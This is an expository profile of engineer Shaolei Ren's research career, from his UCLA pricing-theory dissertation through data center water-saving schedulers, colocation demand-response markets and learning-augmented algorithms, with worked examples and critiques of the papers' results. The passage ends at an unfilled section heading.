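# Shaolei Ren: research career from a UCLA doctorate to sustainable computing at UC Riverside

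## Education, academic posts and honors

Shaolei Ren is an electrical and computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies how much electricity and water computing uses and how it affects public health. He became widely known through a 2023 paper that estimated the water use of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Journalists around the world asked him for interviews, and government agencies in the United States and Europe cited his work in their water policy reports, as Danelski recounts in *The Unquenchable Thirst of AI*, a profile for the university. By then Ren had worked on data centers for more than a decade. He came to them from pricing theory, and his doctoral work dealt more with what a phone company should charge than with the environment.

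### How data centers use water

A data center houses servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The servers constantly give off heat. In the common design that Danelski describes, a loop of chilled water carries the heat from the server rooms to a cooling tower, where some water evaporates and removes the heat. The water used for this cooling is on-site water, while off-site water is used to generate the data center's electricity. Many power plants spin a turbine with steam, then condense the steam with cooler water from a lake or river, some of which evaporates in the plant's own towers.

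Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a source or a public supply, whether or not it goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A plant that draws 100 liters from a river and returns 98 has withdrawn 100 liters and consumed 2. Engineers compare sites by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters consumed per kilowatt-hour of server energy, where a lower number is better despite the name.

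These definitions can change an estimate greatly. According to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), data centers in the United States consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year on site. One analysis cited by the foundation put off-site consumption at 211 billion gallons for 2023, eleven or twelve times as much. On-site use is smaller, but it draws on the supplies of particular towns, since municipal systems provide 97% of the water that data centers use.

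### Degrees and posts

Ren's own web page gives the following record.

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | B.E., electronics and information engineering |
| 2006–2008 | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | M.Phil., electronic and computer engineering (advisor: Khaled Letaief) |
| 2008–2012 | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Ph.D., electrical engineering (advisor: Mihaela van der Schaar) |
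| August 2012–June 2015 | Florida International University (FIU), Miami | Assistant professor of computing and information sciences |
| July 2015–June 2019 | University of California, Riverside | Assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering |
| From July 2019 | University of California, Riverside | Associate professor; also cooperating faculty in computer science and engineering |

Biographies disagree about Ren's current title, but "associate professor" is better supported. Danelski, writing for the University of California, used it in March 2026. It also appears on Ren's page, where the latest news item dates from February 2025, and in *Shaolei Ren*, an undated biography from the Federation of American Scientists. Aspen Digital's *Shaolei Ren*, also undated, has "Professor". Ren may have been promoted after March 2026, or Aspen Digital may have used the title loosely.

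### Pricing theory at UCLA

At UCLA, Ren belonged to a research lab whose name included economics, networks, communication systems, informatics and multimedia. His dissertation, *Strategic Pricing and Resource Allocation* (Ren, 2012), works out how a company selling a network service should set its price when customers act in their own interests.

The framework is a Stackelberg game, a standard economic model in which a leader moves first and followers respond. Here the provider leads by setting the price. It solves the problem backwards, working out what each user would buy at any given price, adding up the purchases, and then looking for the price that earns the most.

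Here is an illustration with two users. The numbers are invented, but the form of the users' preferences comes from the dissertation. Suppose that $b$ units of a service are worth $6\ln(1+b)$ to the first user and $12\ln(1+b)$ to the second, and that each unit costs the provider 1 to supply. At a price $p$, a user keeps buying until a little more service is worth exactly $p$. That gives purchases of $6/p-1$ and $12/p-1$, so the provider's profit is

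$$(p-1)\left(\frac{18}{p}-2\right),$$

which peaks at $p=3$. The first user buys 1 unit, the second buys 3, and the profit is 8. A provider who took those 4 units of demand for granted might raise the price to 4 and expect a profit of 12. Purchases would shrink to 2.5 units and the profit would be 7.5.

The dissertation's cases are harder because the users often affect one another. In one chapter, several users send signals through a shared relay and interfere with each other. Ren proved that the resulting game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, where no user gains by changing its own transmission power alone, and that the users can reach it by repeated adjustment. Another chapter is about how a wireless carrier chooses its data plans. If the carrier builds too little capacity, demand may swing back and forth instead of settling. A third is about whether a video or blogging platform should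 tax its contributors for each view or pay them. Paying them is better when, for instance, content is expensive to make or each view brings in a lot of advertising money.

Chapter 5, which covers the last application, points toward Ren's later career. A wireless carrier runs a data center with its own renewable power supply and buys the rest of its electricity at a price that changes hourly. Some jobs need an immediate answer, while others, such as backups or the processing of large batches of images, can wait in a queue. Every hour the carrier sets a price for this deferrable work and decides how much of the queue to process, without knowing what electricity will cost tomorrow or how strong the wind will be. Ren's method for making these decisions, Dyn-SP (dynamic scheduling and pricing), is an online algorithm, meaning that it decides step by step without knowing the future.

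Dyn-SP uses current conditions, including the queue length, $q$, and a parameter, $V$, which the operator raises to favor profit over short waits. It picks the price $p$ that minimizes $b(p)\,[q-Vp]$, where $b(p)$ is the amount of work customers submit at that price. Dividing by $-V$ shows that this is the same as maximizing $b(p)\,(p-q/V)$, the ordinary profit formula with $q/V$ in place of the cost per unit. A longer queue therefore affects the price in the same way as a higher unit cost. In the two-user illustration, if the queue grew until $q/V$ went from 1 to 2.25, the best price would rise from 3 to 4.5 and purchases would fall from 4 units to 2.

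The scheduling rule uses renewable power first, since it is free. The carrier buys electricity from the grid for deferrable jobs only when the price is at or below

$$\frac{q}{V(1+\gamma)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the cooling energy needed per unit of server energy. Ren set $\gamma$ at 0.75 in his simulations. With an electricity price of 0.10, in the simulations' own units, and $V=10$, the carrier starts buying once the queue reaches 1.75 units of work. With $V=1{,}000$ it holds out until the queue reaches 175.

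Ren then proved how well this does against a rival with foresight. The rival divides time into blocks of $T$ steps and knows in advance everything that will happen within each block. Dyn-SP's average profit falls short of the rival's by at most

$$\frac{B+D(T-1)}{V},$$

where $B$ and $D$ are constants that depend on how much work can arrive or leave in one step. The queue, meanwhile, never grows beyond a limit roughly proportional to $V$. So an operator can push the profit gap as close to zero as it likes and pays for it in waiting time. The proof follows half the square of the queue length, a quantity that shoots up when work piles up. At each step Dyn-SP minimizes an upper bound on the growth of this quantity minus $V$ times the profit. No other choice does better on that score in that step, the rival's included, and adding up the steps gives the result.

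The theorem's attraction is that it holds however electricity prices and renewable supply vary within fixed limits, so the carrier needs no forecast or statistical model of the weather. But it depends on every other assumption in the model. The servers are identical, cost nothing to switch on or off, and are never all in use. Cooling power depends only on the number of active servers. Ren's own formulas make that relationship linear, but the theorem doesn't require it. The carrier knows how its customers respond to price, and they respond exactly as the formula predicts. The proof does not establish what a real carrier would earn if any of these assumptions failed.

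The guarantee itself can also be weak. Ren's simulations ran for 2,000 steps. Compared with a policy with advance information about all of them, the permitted loss is $(B+1999D)/V$, and making it small requires a very large $V$ and tolerance for very long queues. Ren concedes that the bound may be loose in some settings and uses the simulations to show that the algorithm does better in practice. The simulations combined rescaled records of California electricity prices and renewable supply with randomly generated customer demand. At about the same average delay, Dyn-SP earned more than a version with a fixed price, a version that ignored cooling energy when scheduling, and a simple rule of maximizing immediate profit and processing every job as soon as possible. I think this fairly tests the algorithm's logic, except that the simulated customers were drawn from the same formula that Dyn-SP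 assumes.

 The model charges the carrier for the energy that cooling takes and has no term for water.

### Data centers before Florida

According to the written record, Ren began switching to cloud computing and data centers while still a doctoral student. From June to September 2011, he interned in the eXtreme Computing Group at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, where Yuxiong He and Sameh Elnikety mentored him. Danelski's profile places the switch later, after Ren's early research at FIU on economic theory and wireless systems.

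*Provably-Efficient Job Scheduling for Energy and Fairness in Geographically Distributed Data Centers*, written with He and Fei Xu, followed in 2012. According to its title, the paper is about dividing jobs among data centers in different places, taking into account both energy use and fairness to those who submit the jobs. Of the sixteen papers in the dissertation's publication list, it is the only one without van der Schaar as a co-author and the only one with data centers in its title.

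Ren continued this line of work in Miami. According to FIU's *Research Profile*, he worked with Microsoft Research on systems that mix different kinds of processors, and developed online algorithms to run data centers on renewable power while capping their use of other energy. The material in chapter 5 appeared in 2013 at Infocom, a large conference on computer networking. Ren also began studying water in 2012, while he was in Florida.

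### Honors and public roles

Ren received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for promising junior faculty, in 2015, the year he moved to Riverside. According to UC Riverside's *CAREER* page, the project dealt with power management in colocation data centers, where an operator supplies the space, power and cooling and several tenants run their own servers.

Ren has won paper awards at two conferences. e-Energy, ACM's main conference on energy systems, honored him in 2016 and 2024. Aspen Digital lists a 2016 award from the IEEE International Conference on Communications (ICC), and FIU lists an ICC best paper award from 2009. His dissertation's publication list has no ICC 2009 paper, so that award was probably for work he had done in Hong Kong.

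Neither Ren's page nor Aspen Digital's biography names the paper that won the 2016 ICC award or the 2024 e-Energy award. e-Energy's top prize in 2024, the Best Paper Award, went to Ivo Varenhorst, Johann Hurink and Marco Gerards for a paper on flexible electricity demand, according to the University of Twente's *Ivo Varenhorst wins ACM e-Energy 2024 Best Paper Award*, so Ren presumably won one of the conference's other paper awards.

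Since 2023, Ren has spent much of his time on audiences outside engineering. In the fall of 2024 he gave a talk at TED AI in Vienna titled "AI Consumes a Lot of Water – But Why?" (Danelski 2025, *Professor's TED Talk warns of AI's hidden water costs*). He has sat on expert panels of two United Nations bodies, UN Trade and Development and the UN Environment Programme. According to his web page, he also serves on the steering committee of the Project for Water Security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Aspen Digital lists him in its working group on AI for food security.

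In his public writing and talks, Ren tends to present data without taking sides on whether data centers should be built. He wrote an article on AI's water use for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, one of the companies whose data centers he studies. In February 2026 he gave a presentation to the Vermont legislature. His slides, *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), open by stating that he was arguing neither for nor against building data centers and that each project needs its own evaluation. He told legislators that the country has no "national reservoir" and that data centers draw mostly drinking water from municipal systems. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, more than 90% of them small or medium-sized. Where a system has no spare capacity, he explained, a data center often has to use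 dry cooling, which saves water but can add to the load on the power grid during summer peaks.

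## Simulations of water-saving data centers in Florida

Ren's water research began in 2012, when he was looking for a subject where he could make a difference and noticed that irrigation systems in Miami switched on during rainstorms. He considered writing algorithms to control them, but other computer scientists had already published several papers on that. He then considered the water that computers use. "Instead of computers for water, maybe water for computers," he told Danelski. He found no academic research on the subject, only a blog in which an Amazon engineer confirmed that data centers had a water problem. The engineer was probably James Hamilton, an Amazon vice president. In *Our cloud is thirsty!*, a set of slides from his Florida years, Ren quotes Hamilton calling water "tomorrow's big problem".

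A year later, Ren presented his first paper on water use at a conference in Germany. It dealt with dividing work among several data centers, so it was almost certainly *Optimizing Water Efficiency in Distributed Data Centers*, published in the proceedings of a 2013 conference on cloud and green computing. That October, *Batch job scheduling for Reducing Water footprints in data center* (Ren, 2013) addressed a single site. His algorithm, BREW, postponed jobs to hours when they would need less water. In simulation, it cut a combined score for water and electricity cost by over 24% and added about 30 minutes of delay.

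The National Science Foundation (NSF) turned down Ren's first grant application on the subject and funded the second. FIU's grant page, *CSR*, lists the award number as 1423137 and the dates as October 2014 to September 2016. Gang Quan of FIU co-led the project, and the participants included two doctoral students, Mohammad A. Islam and Kishwar Ahmed, who became lead authors on the main papers. After Ren moved to California, the project had a second award number, CNS-1565474.

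Danelski's claim that Ren "stood alone" in studying the industry's water use is overstated. Ren's project page at UC Riverside, *Improving Data Center Water Efficiency via Online Resource Management*, lists a 2009 paper by Sharma and colleagues at HP Labs on measuring and managing water efficiency in data centers. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced WUE in 2011, and Facebook became the first operator to publish its own figures, according to Data Center Knowledge. On the project page, Ren claims only to have been the first to manage computing work to save water, which is more plausible.

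### Why the hour and the place matter

All of Ren's water papers from this period build on the observation that the water needed for a kilowatt-hour of computing varies with time and place. On site, it varies with the weather because cooling towers depend on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the surrounding air. When the wet-bulb temperature is low, the outside air removes more of the heat directly and less water evaporates. Ren now advises against training AI models in the heat of the day, which he compares to watering a lawn at noon.

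Off site, the reason is the mix of power plants. Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Exploiting Spatio-Temporal Diversity for Water Saving in Geo-Distributed Data Centers*, a paper that appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018, used these figures:

| Source of electricity | Water (liters per kWh) | Carbon (grams per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 1.13 | 766 |
| Nuclear | 2.27 | 15 |
| Imports | 1.8 | 562 |
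| Renewable, apart from hydropower | 0.225 | 22.5 |
| Hydropower | 78.9, or 0 if excluded | 13.5 |

By these figures, replacing thermal power with nuclear power cuts carbon emissions by 98% but doubles water use. Scheduling work to use low-carbon electricity can therefore increase water use. Saving energy doesn't reliably save water either, because two schedules can use the same amount of electricity but very different amounts of water.

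Most of the water in the table's hydropower row evaporates from reservoirs, and analysts often leave this evaporation out. For a grid with 90% thermal power and 10% hydropower, the table gives 8.9 liters per kilowatt-hour with reservoir evaporation and 1.0 without it.

WUE is also defined inconsistently. Ren's early papers followed The Green Grid in adding on-site and off-site water together. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Ren and Islam co-wrote, uses the term for on-site water and gives electricity a separate rate. The difference is large at Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, for which Ren's project page lists an on-site figure of 0.52 liters per kilowatt-hour and an estimated total of more than 3.6.

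The two papers also differ on how to classify blowdown, the water that operators drain from a cooling tower to limit mineral buildup. The early work counts it as consumption, while the 2026 paper counts it as discharge. Blowdown equals 50% of the evaporated water if the tower concentrates minerals threefold before draining, and about 11% if it concentrates them tenfold.

Neither version of WUE measures how much useful work the servers do, so a data center with a good WUE can still waste water on idle machines. In *The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads*, Lei, Lu and colleagues propose measuring liters per unit of computing instead.

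### How WACE schedules jobs

*Exploiting Temporal Diversity of Water Efficiency to Make Data Center Less "Thirsty"* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2014) turned the observation into an online algorithm called WACE (water, carbon and electricity). Ren was the third of the four authors. WACE handles batch jobs, such as scientific computing, that can wait a few hours. At the start of each hour, it sets how many servers will work on them and at what speed.

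The paper calculates an hour's water use as

$$w=\varepsilon_{\text{on}}E+\varepsilon_{\text{off}}\max(kE-R,\,0).$$

Here $E$ is the energy the servers use and $R$ is the data center's own renewable supply. The overhead factor $k$ is the whole building's energy use divided by that of its servers. $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the liters of water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour of server energy, and $\varepsilon_{\text{off}}$ is the liters consumed off site per kilowatt-hour of grid electricity.

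If the servers use 10,000 kWh in a warm hour and the on-site rate is 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, cooling takes 10,000 liters. With an overhead factor of 1.2, the building needs 12,000 kWh, of which solar panels supply 2,000 and the grid 10,000. At an off-site rate of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, the grid electricity adds 18,000 liters, for a total of 28,000. In a cooler hour, with on-site and off-site rates of 0.6 and 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, the same work takes 6,000 plus 15,000 liters, or 21,000. Delaying the work until the cooler hour therefore uses a quarter less water and the same amount of electricity.

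Waiting for the best possible hour could delay jobs indefinitely. WACE deals with this as Dyn-SP did in Ren's dissertation, by weighing cost against the length $q$ of the queue of unfinished jobs. Each hour it minimizes

$$Vg-qb,$$

where $b$ is the amount of batch work done in that hour and $g$ is the hour's cost: the electricity bill plus water and carbon, each multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses. As in Dyn-SP, a larger $V$ means longer waits.

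For example, suppose the objective includes only water use, with a weight of 1 per liter, and each unit of queued work needs 1 kWh of server energy. Once the solar power has run out, a unit of work takes $1+1.2\times1.8=3.16$ liters in the warm hour and $0.6+1.2\times1.5=2.4$ liters in the cool one. With $V=1{,}000$, WACE buys grid electricity for batch jobs only if more than 3,160 units are waiting in the warm hour, or more than 2,400 in the cool hour. A queue of 2,800 units would mostly wait for cooler weather, while a queue of 4,000 would run in either hour.

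WACE comes with the same kind of guarantee as Dyn-SP, though the paper leaves out the proof.

### A simulated year in California

The team tested WACE on a simulated data center with 300,000 identical servers and a peak power of 64 megawatts. The simulation covered a year in one-hour steps. It used workload records from earlier research, along with temperatures from Mountain View, California, and the state's power-plant mix from October 2012 to September 2013. The team compared WACE with three other schedulers. SAVING minimized only the electricity bill, CARBON minimized only carbon emissions, and ALWAYS ran every job as soon as possible, which the team describes as common practice.

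| Scheduler | Water, compared with WACE | Carbon, compared with WACE | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WACE | – | – | about 4 hours |
| SAVING | 27% more | 23% more | about 3 hours |
| CARBON | 25% more | 7.4% more | about 3 hours |
| ALWAYS | 38.5% more | 39% more | 1 hour |

The abstract misstates the main result. It reports that WACE reduces water consumption by 27% compared with state-of-the-art schedulers, but 27% is how much more water SAVING used than WACE. If WACE uses 100 liters and SAVING uses 127, WACE saves 27 of the 127 liters, or about 21%. WACE used 20% less water than CARBON and 28% less than ALWAYS.

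Even this saving came partly from WACE letting jobs wait about an hour longer than a scheduler that minimizes only carbon. The longer wait is probably also why the carbon-only scheduler emitted 7.4% more carbon than WACE. Islam and colleagues also compared the schedulers at equal delays, from 2 to 12 hours, and WACE still used the least water every time. Electricity use hardly changed when they varied the weights on water and carbon, which means that the extra water savings came from timing. Both results are better evidence for the method than the headline figure.

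Part of the simulated saving may be water that no scheduler could save, because the 2014 paper almost certainly counts evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. It plots California's off-site rate over three days on an axis that runs from 2 to 10 liters per kilowatt-hour. Without hydropower, no combination of the sources in the later paper's table could exceed 2.27, and that paper puts California's average at 0.19. Counting hydropower makes the rate swing widely as dams generate more or less of the state's electricity, which gives a scheduler more variation to exploit, even though water evaporates from reservoirs regardless of when a job runs.

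### Several sites under one water cap

Web searches and purchases can't be delayed for four hours, but a company with several data centers can choose where to process them. In *Water-Constrained Geographic Load Balancing in Data Centers*, Islam, Ren and colleagues (2015) designed an algorithm called WATCH to make that choice. It aims to minimize operating cost while keeping annual water use under a cap. WATCH tracks how far water use has exceeded its allowance so far, and gives water more weight in the next hour's decision when the overrun is larger. The researchers simulated 175,000 servers in California, North Carolina, New York and New Mexico. A scheduler that ignored water used an average of 177,000 liters an hour. WATCH kept to a cap 20% lower, at 142,000 liters, and raised operating cost, including a penalty for slow responses, by about 3%. A 5% cut in water use raised the cost by less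 than 1%.

The savings came from moving work away from New Mexico, which had the cheapest electricity and the highest water use per kilowatt-hour. The tighter the cap, the more work went to California. Yet the paper opens with California's drought, then in its fourth year, as an example of why data centers should save water. The combined cap counts a liter the same in every state. The paper also presents a version that addresses this by capping each site's cooling water separately, and in simulation it too met a 20% cut at low cost.

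Ren and Islam returned to the problem in the 2026 paper with Talukder and colleagues. They multiply each liter used by a data center and the power plants that supply it by a factor for how scarce water is in that county and month. They warn that minimizing unadjusted liters can worsen water stress by shifting demand to electricity from drier places. Of the more than 4,000 US data center locations they examined, nearly 75% face at least one month of elevated water stress a year. Scheduling cut scarcity-adjusted water use by up to 25%, but they call their analysis an "offline upper bound". It assumes future conditions are known, so a working scheduler would probably save less.

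### What simulation leaves open

A trace-based simulation can rerun the same year under a different scheduler, with the same weather and the same jobs, which a working data center can't do. This makes it a good test of whether a rule works as intended and how sensitive it is to mistakes. For example, when the WATCH team made the algorithm overestimate incoming work by 20%, costs rose by only about 4%.

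The size of the savings is less certain because good data were scarce. For the multi-site version of WACE, Islam and colleagues had no year-long records of batch jobs, so they repeated shorter ones and added 30% random noise. For three of the four sites, they had only monthly figures on the power-plant mix and created the hourly variation by adding 15% randomness. The algorithm saves water by exploiting differences between hours, and some of those differences were randomly generated. The on-site rate for Iowa, 2.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, is identical to the one the paper reports for eBay's cooling facilities. The resulting 25% water saving is best taken as a sign that the method can work with several sites. The WATCH paper acknowledges these limits and says it does not intend to emphasize its quantitative results.

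Only a deployment could show how much water a data center would use on site, whether operators would accept the delays, and how repeatedly switching servers off affects the hardware. Even then, the water used off site by power plants would be hard to measure. The formula applies the grid's average water use to every kilowatt-hour, but when a data center moves work to another hour, particular power plants raise or lower their output, and their water use may be far from that average.

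The NSF project was supposed to include prototypes as well as simulations, but the WACE and WATCH results come from simulation alone. Islam and colleagues cite the difficulty of putting WATCH into a real system. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *WaterWise* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, describes a scheduler that weighs carbon and water together. It cut water use by 10.2% and carbon by 21.7% compared with a baseline, using recorded Google workloads at double the normal request rate.

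No commercial operator appears to have reported scheduling its work by water efficiency. The closest example is in European research computing. *GreenDirector* (Iglesias Blanco, Heredia and colleagues, 2026) added an environmental score to the schedulers of two working networks, AI4EOSC and DIRAC. The score weights carbon at 71% and water scarcity at 29%, and it counts only the water used to generate electricity, not for cooling. In a preliminary trial on DIRAC with jobs from a neutrino research project, carbon efficiency improved by 49.5%, but the researchers could not control the conditions. In a simulation of 133,631 DIRAC jobs, carbon emissions fell by 42.8%, while the impact on scarce water rose by 55.6% from a very low starting point.

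## Markets and experiments for shared data centers, with Adam Wierman

The schedulers in Ren's water papers decide when and where servers work. A company like Google can use these schedulers because it owns both the building and the servers. In a colocation data center, the tenants own the servers and the operator cannot control them. Ren's CAREER project was about saving power in such buildings. FIU recorded the award on May 1, 2015, two months before Ren moved to Riverside, where the project continued.

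*Paying to Save* (Islam, Mahmud and colleagues, 2015) attributed 37% of the electricity used by US data centers, excluding small server rooms, to colocation, and less than 8% to the largest cloud companies. Under a common type of contract, tenants paid about 150 to 200 dollars per kilowatt per month for the power they reserved, however much they used, so they saved nothing by switching off idle servers. Their servers ran at only 10 to 15% of capacity on average, and an idle server can draw up to 60% of its peak power.

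Charging tenants for the energy they use solves only part of the problem. Utilities also charge the operator for the building's highest demand in the month, and this charge can make up over 40% of the bill. Tenants who pay only for energy have no reason to avoid peaking at the same time.

Demand response means cutting or shifting electricity use, usually for payment, when the grid is short of power. In *Colocation Demand Response*, Ren and Islam described a "split incentive" in shared data centers, where the operator wants the payment but only the tenants can turn off the servers. Operators therefore tend to start their backup diesel generators instead, which emit over 50 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of energy as a typical coal-fired power plant, according to UC Riverside's project page. Ren and his co-authors warned about these emissions in 2016, years before he studied the health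 costs of AI.

### Bidding to cut power

Shaolei Ren's collaboration with Adam Wierman, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at Caltech, goes back at least to *Greening Multi-Tenant Data Center Demand Response* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2015). The Ren named in that citation is Xiaoqi Ren of Caltech; Shaolei Ren is the third author and Wierman the fourth. Wierman had already co-written a paper on pricing demand response at data centers whose operators control the servers.

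The 2015 paper introduces ColoEDR, a market for grid emergencies in which the operator has a contract to cut its demand by a fixed amount, $\delta$. It uses supply function bidding, a method common in electricity markets. Each tenant submits a single number, $b$, which commits it to cutting

$$\delta-\frac{b}{p}$$

kilowatt-hours if the operator pays $p$ per kilowatt-hour. A lower bid means a larger cut at any given price. The operator then chooses one price for all tenants and covers the rest of $\delta$ with diesel, keeping its total bill as low as possible.

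Suppose an operator with two tenants has to cut 1,000 kWh, and diesel power costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the first tenant, cutting one more kilowatt-hour costs nothing at first, and the cost rises by 0.1 cents with each kilowatt-hour cut. For the second tenant, it rises by 0.15 cents. If both treat the price as given, their equilibrium bids are 182.40 and 201.60 dollars. From these the operator can work out its bill at different prices:

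| Price (cents per kWh) | Tenants cut (kWh) | Diesel supplies (kWh) | Operator's bill (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 171 | 829 | 285 |
| 24 | 400 | 600 | 276 |
| 30 | 720 | 280 | 300 |

The operator's cheapest option is to pay 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the first tenant cuts 240 kWh and the second cuts 160 kWh. Each stops when cutting one more kilowatt-hour would cost it 24 cents. A higher price would bring larger cuts, but the operator would have to pay that price for every kilowatt-hour cut.

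This keeps the tenants' cuts below 500 kWh, the amount that would minimize everyone's combined cost. At that point, a further cut would cost as much as diesel. The total, including the tenants' own costs, would be 225 dollars, compared with 228 dollars under the market's outcome.

Chen and colleagues proved that with $N$ tenants who treat the price as given, this gap is never more than

$$\frac{\alpha\delta}{2N},$$

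where $\alpha$ is the cost of diesel power per kilowatt-hour. In the example, the limit is 75 dollars and the actual gap is 3. The limit doubles if tenants bid strategically to move the price, and the proof then needs an extra assumption, that even a tenant's first cut costs it something. Both limits shrink as the number of tenants grows. The theorems also assume that further cuts never get cheaper and that the best outcome uses some diesel.

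In the example, the market's outcome costs only 1.3% more than the best one but burns 20% more diesel. Chen and colleagues proved that in the worst case the market can rely almost entirely on diesel when the best outcome uses almost none. This can happen when a dominant tenant's cuts cost just under the price of diesel, so replacing them with diesel adds little to the total cost. The paper's "social cost" includes the cost of running the generator but not the harm from its exhaust.

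They consider a dominant tenant unlikely because tenants are usually of similar size. That is less certain in wholesale data centers, which mainly serve tenants using 500 kilowatts or more each.

The researchers tested the market in a simulated data center in Ashburn, Virginia, with three tenants, each running 2,000 servers. The simulation followed the regional grid operator's emergency calls on January 7, 2014, a day of extreme cold, scaled down to a maximum of 900 kWh. Even with only three tenants, the total cost was close to the minimum and well below that of using diesel alone. Diesel use was slightly above the best possible level. However, the researchers calculated the tenants' costs from a formula for delays and chose how much each tenant minded waiting.

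### A reward tested on real servers

In RECO, the system in *Paying to Save*, the operator offers tenants a reward for each kilowatt-hour they save, without asking for bids. It sets the reward every 15 minutes, using tenants' responses to past rewards to minimize the sum of its electricity bill, the reward payments and any increase in the monthly peak charge.

Islam and colleagues ran RECO for 48 hours on five servers with two tenants. One tenant sorted large files, and the other answered database requests like those a social network handles. The operator's costs fell by more than 10%, and the tenants earned back 6.5% and 3.5% of their rent. Sorting jobs stayed within their 15-minute limit, and at least 95% of database requests were answered within the required half a second.

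In a simulated year in San Francisco with 15 tenants, the operator saved between 19% and 27%, with the largest savings in summer. The tenants' share is up to 15% of rent in the paper's abstract but more than 15% on average in its results.

RECO is designed to save the operator money rather than to save the most energy. In the simulation, it cut average grid power by 41%. Paying tenants the full price of the electricity they saved cut it by 54% but left the operator with less money.

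### Auctions and spare capacity

*An Online Incentive Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2016), which won Ren's 2016 e-Energy award, deals with emergencies that last for hours and affect several data centers. It presents BatchEDR, an auction that pays tenants to postpone batch jobs. Wierman was not an author.

BatchEDR pays each tenant what its participation saves the others. If the cheapest plan without a tenant would cost $1,000, and the others bear $850 of the cost of the plan that includes it, the tenant receives $150. Sun and colleagues proved that no tenant can gain by misreporting its costs in a given round. The proof treats each round separately, so it doesn't rule out gains from a strategy that spans the whole emergency.

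A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had argued against such auctions because tenants must reveal their costs and may receive different prices. BatchEDR has these drawbacks, but it encourages tenants to bid honestly. In a simulation with five data centers and ten tenants, its total cost was within about 5% of the cost of a plan made with full knowledge of the future.

Ren and Wierman also designed markets for power inside a single building. Operators often sell more capacity than they have, expecting that tenants won't all need it at once. *A Market Approach for Handling Power Emergencies in Multi-Tenant Data Center* (Islam, Ren and colleagues, 2016) describes COOP, a system that uses supply function bidding to pay tenants to cut back when demand exceeds capacity. By the paper's estimate, an operator that oversold by 15% would face about 88 hours of overload a year and could pay up to $23.63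 per kilowatt for each of those hours before losing what it gained by overselling.

SpotDC sells unused power capacity for a few minutes at a time to tenants who reserved too little. In Islam, Ren and colleagues (2018), *A Spot Capacity Market to Increase Power Infrastructure Utilization*, tenants submit the most and the least extra power they want for each server rack, with a price for each amount. The researchers tested the market with simulations and a small testbed with eight participating tenants. The operator's profit rose by 9.7%, and the tenants' performance improved by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 on average.

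### Proof, simulation and prototype

The ColoEDR proofs apply to every group of tenants that meets their assumptions, including groups not simulated. Chen and colleagues found the diesel problem through these proofs, and their simulation alone would have missed it. But the theorems describe bids that are already in equilibrium, and real tenants would have to find those bids without knowing one another's costs. In the SpotDC paper, Islam and colleagues call reaching an equilibrium in their own market "a theoretically challenging problem" and leave it for future work.

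The simulations estimate the savings, but only for particular workloads and assumed costs. The RECO prototype shows that real servers can cut their power and still meet deadlines, but it used only five machines. Better evidence for this comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory field study, cited by Chen and colleagues, in which data centers cut their energy use by 10 to 25% without noticeably affecting normal operation.

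None of this shows whether real companies would take part. In the RECO prototype, the researchers decided how the two tenants would respond to each reward. A business might well refuse to switch off servers to get back a few percent of its rent.

### A security risk in shared buildings

Between 2017 and 2021, Ren's group also studied how a hostile tenant could attack a shared data center. According to UC Riverside's project page, the group found that tenants can infer one another's power use, and that a malicious tenant could overload the shared supply and cause outages. Operators who oversell capacity are more exposed because they have less power to spare. Wierman co-wrote the first paper in this line of work.

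The finding also weakens part of the case for SpotDC. The 2018 paper describes collusion over prices as unlikely because tenants don't know who their neighbors are or when those neighbors need extra power, but tenants may know more than that if they can infer one another's power use.

### Learned predictions with a guaranteed limit

Ren's work then moved toward machine learning. UC Riverside's *Professor Ren Receives an NSF Research Grant on Edge Data Centers* describes a three-year project to manage servers with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. From about 2022, Ren and his students published a series of algorithms that use learned predictions but limit the damage if the predictions are wrong. They tested one of the first on data center demand response in 2022.

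Ren's publication list includes a 2023 paper with Wierman, Pengfei Li and Jianyi Yang on an algorithm called RCL (robustness-constrained learning). RCL combines a machine learning model with an "expert", a conventional online algorithm that the operator already trusts. When the model's suggestion could break a set limit, RCL moves it to a decision that respects the limit. The guarantee is

$$\text{cost of RCL}\le(1+\lambda)\times\text{cost of the expert},$$

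for any $\lambda$ above zero that the operator chooses. With $\lambda=0.2$, if the expert would have spent 100 dollars, RCL spends at most 120, however bad the predictions are. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more protection but leaves less room to benefit from good predictions.

The guarantee assumes that costs are convex, which means roughly that each further step away from the best decision adds at least as much cost as the one before. It allows for delayed feedback and for the cost of changing decisions. The guarantee is relative to the expert's cost, so if the expert's cost is three times the minimum, the cost of RCL with $\lambda=0.2$ may be up to 3.6 times the minimum.

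In a 2025 conference paper, Ren, Wierman and their co-authors showed that mixing a model's decisions with an expert's linearly, as a simple average does, cannot guarantee worst-case performance. They proposed a method that adjusts the mix as it runs.

### Students and later joint work

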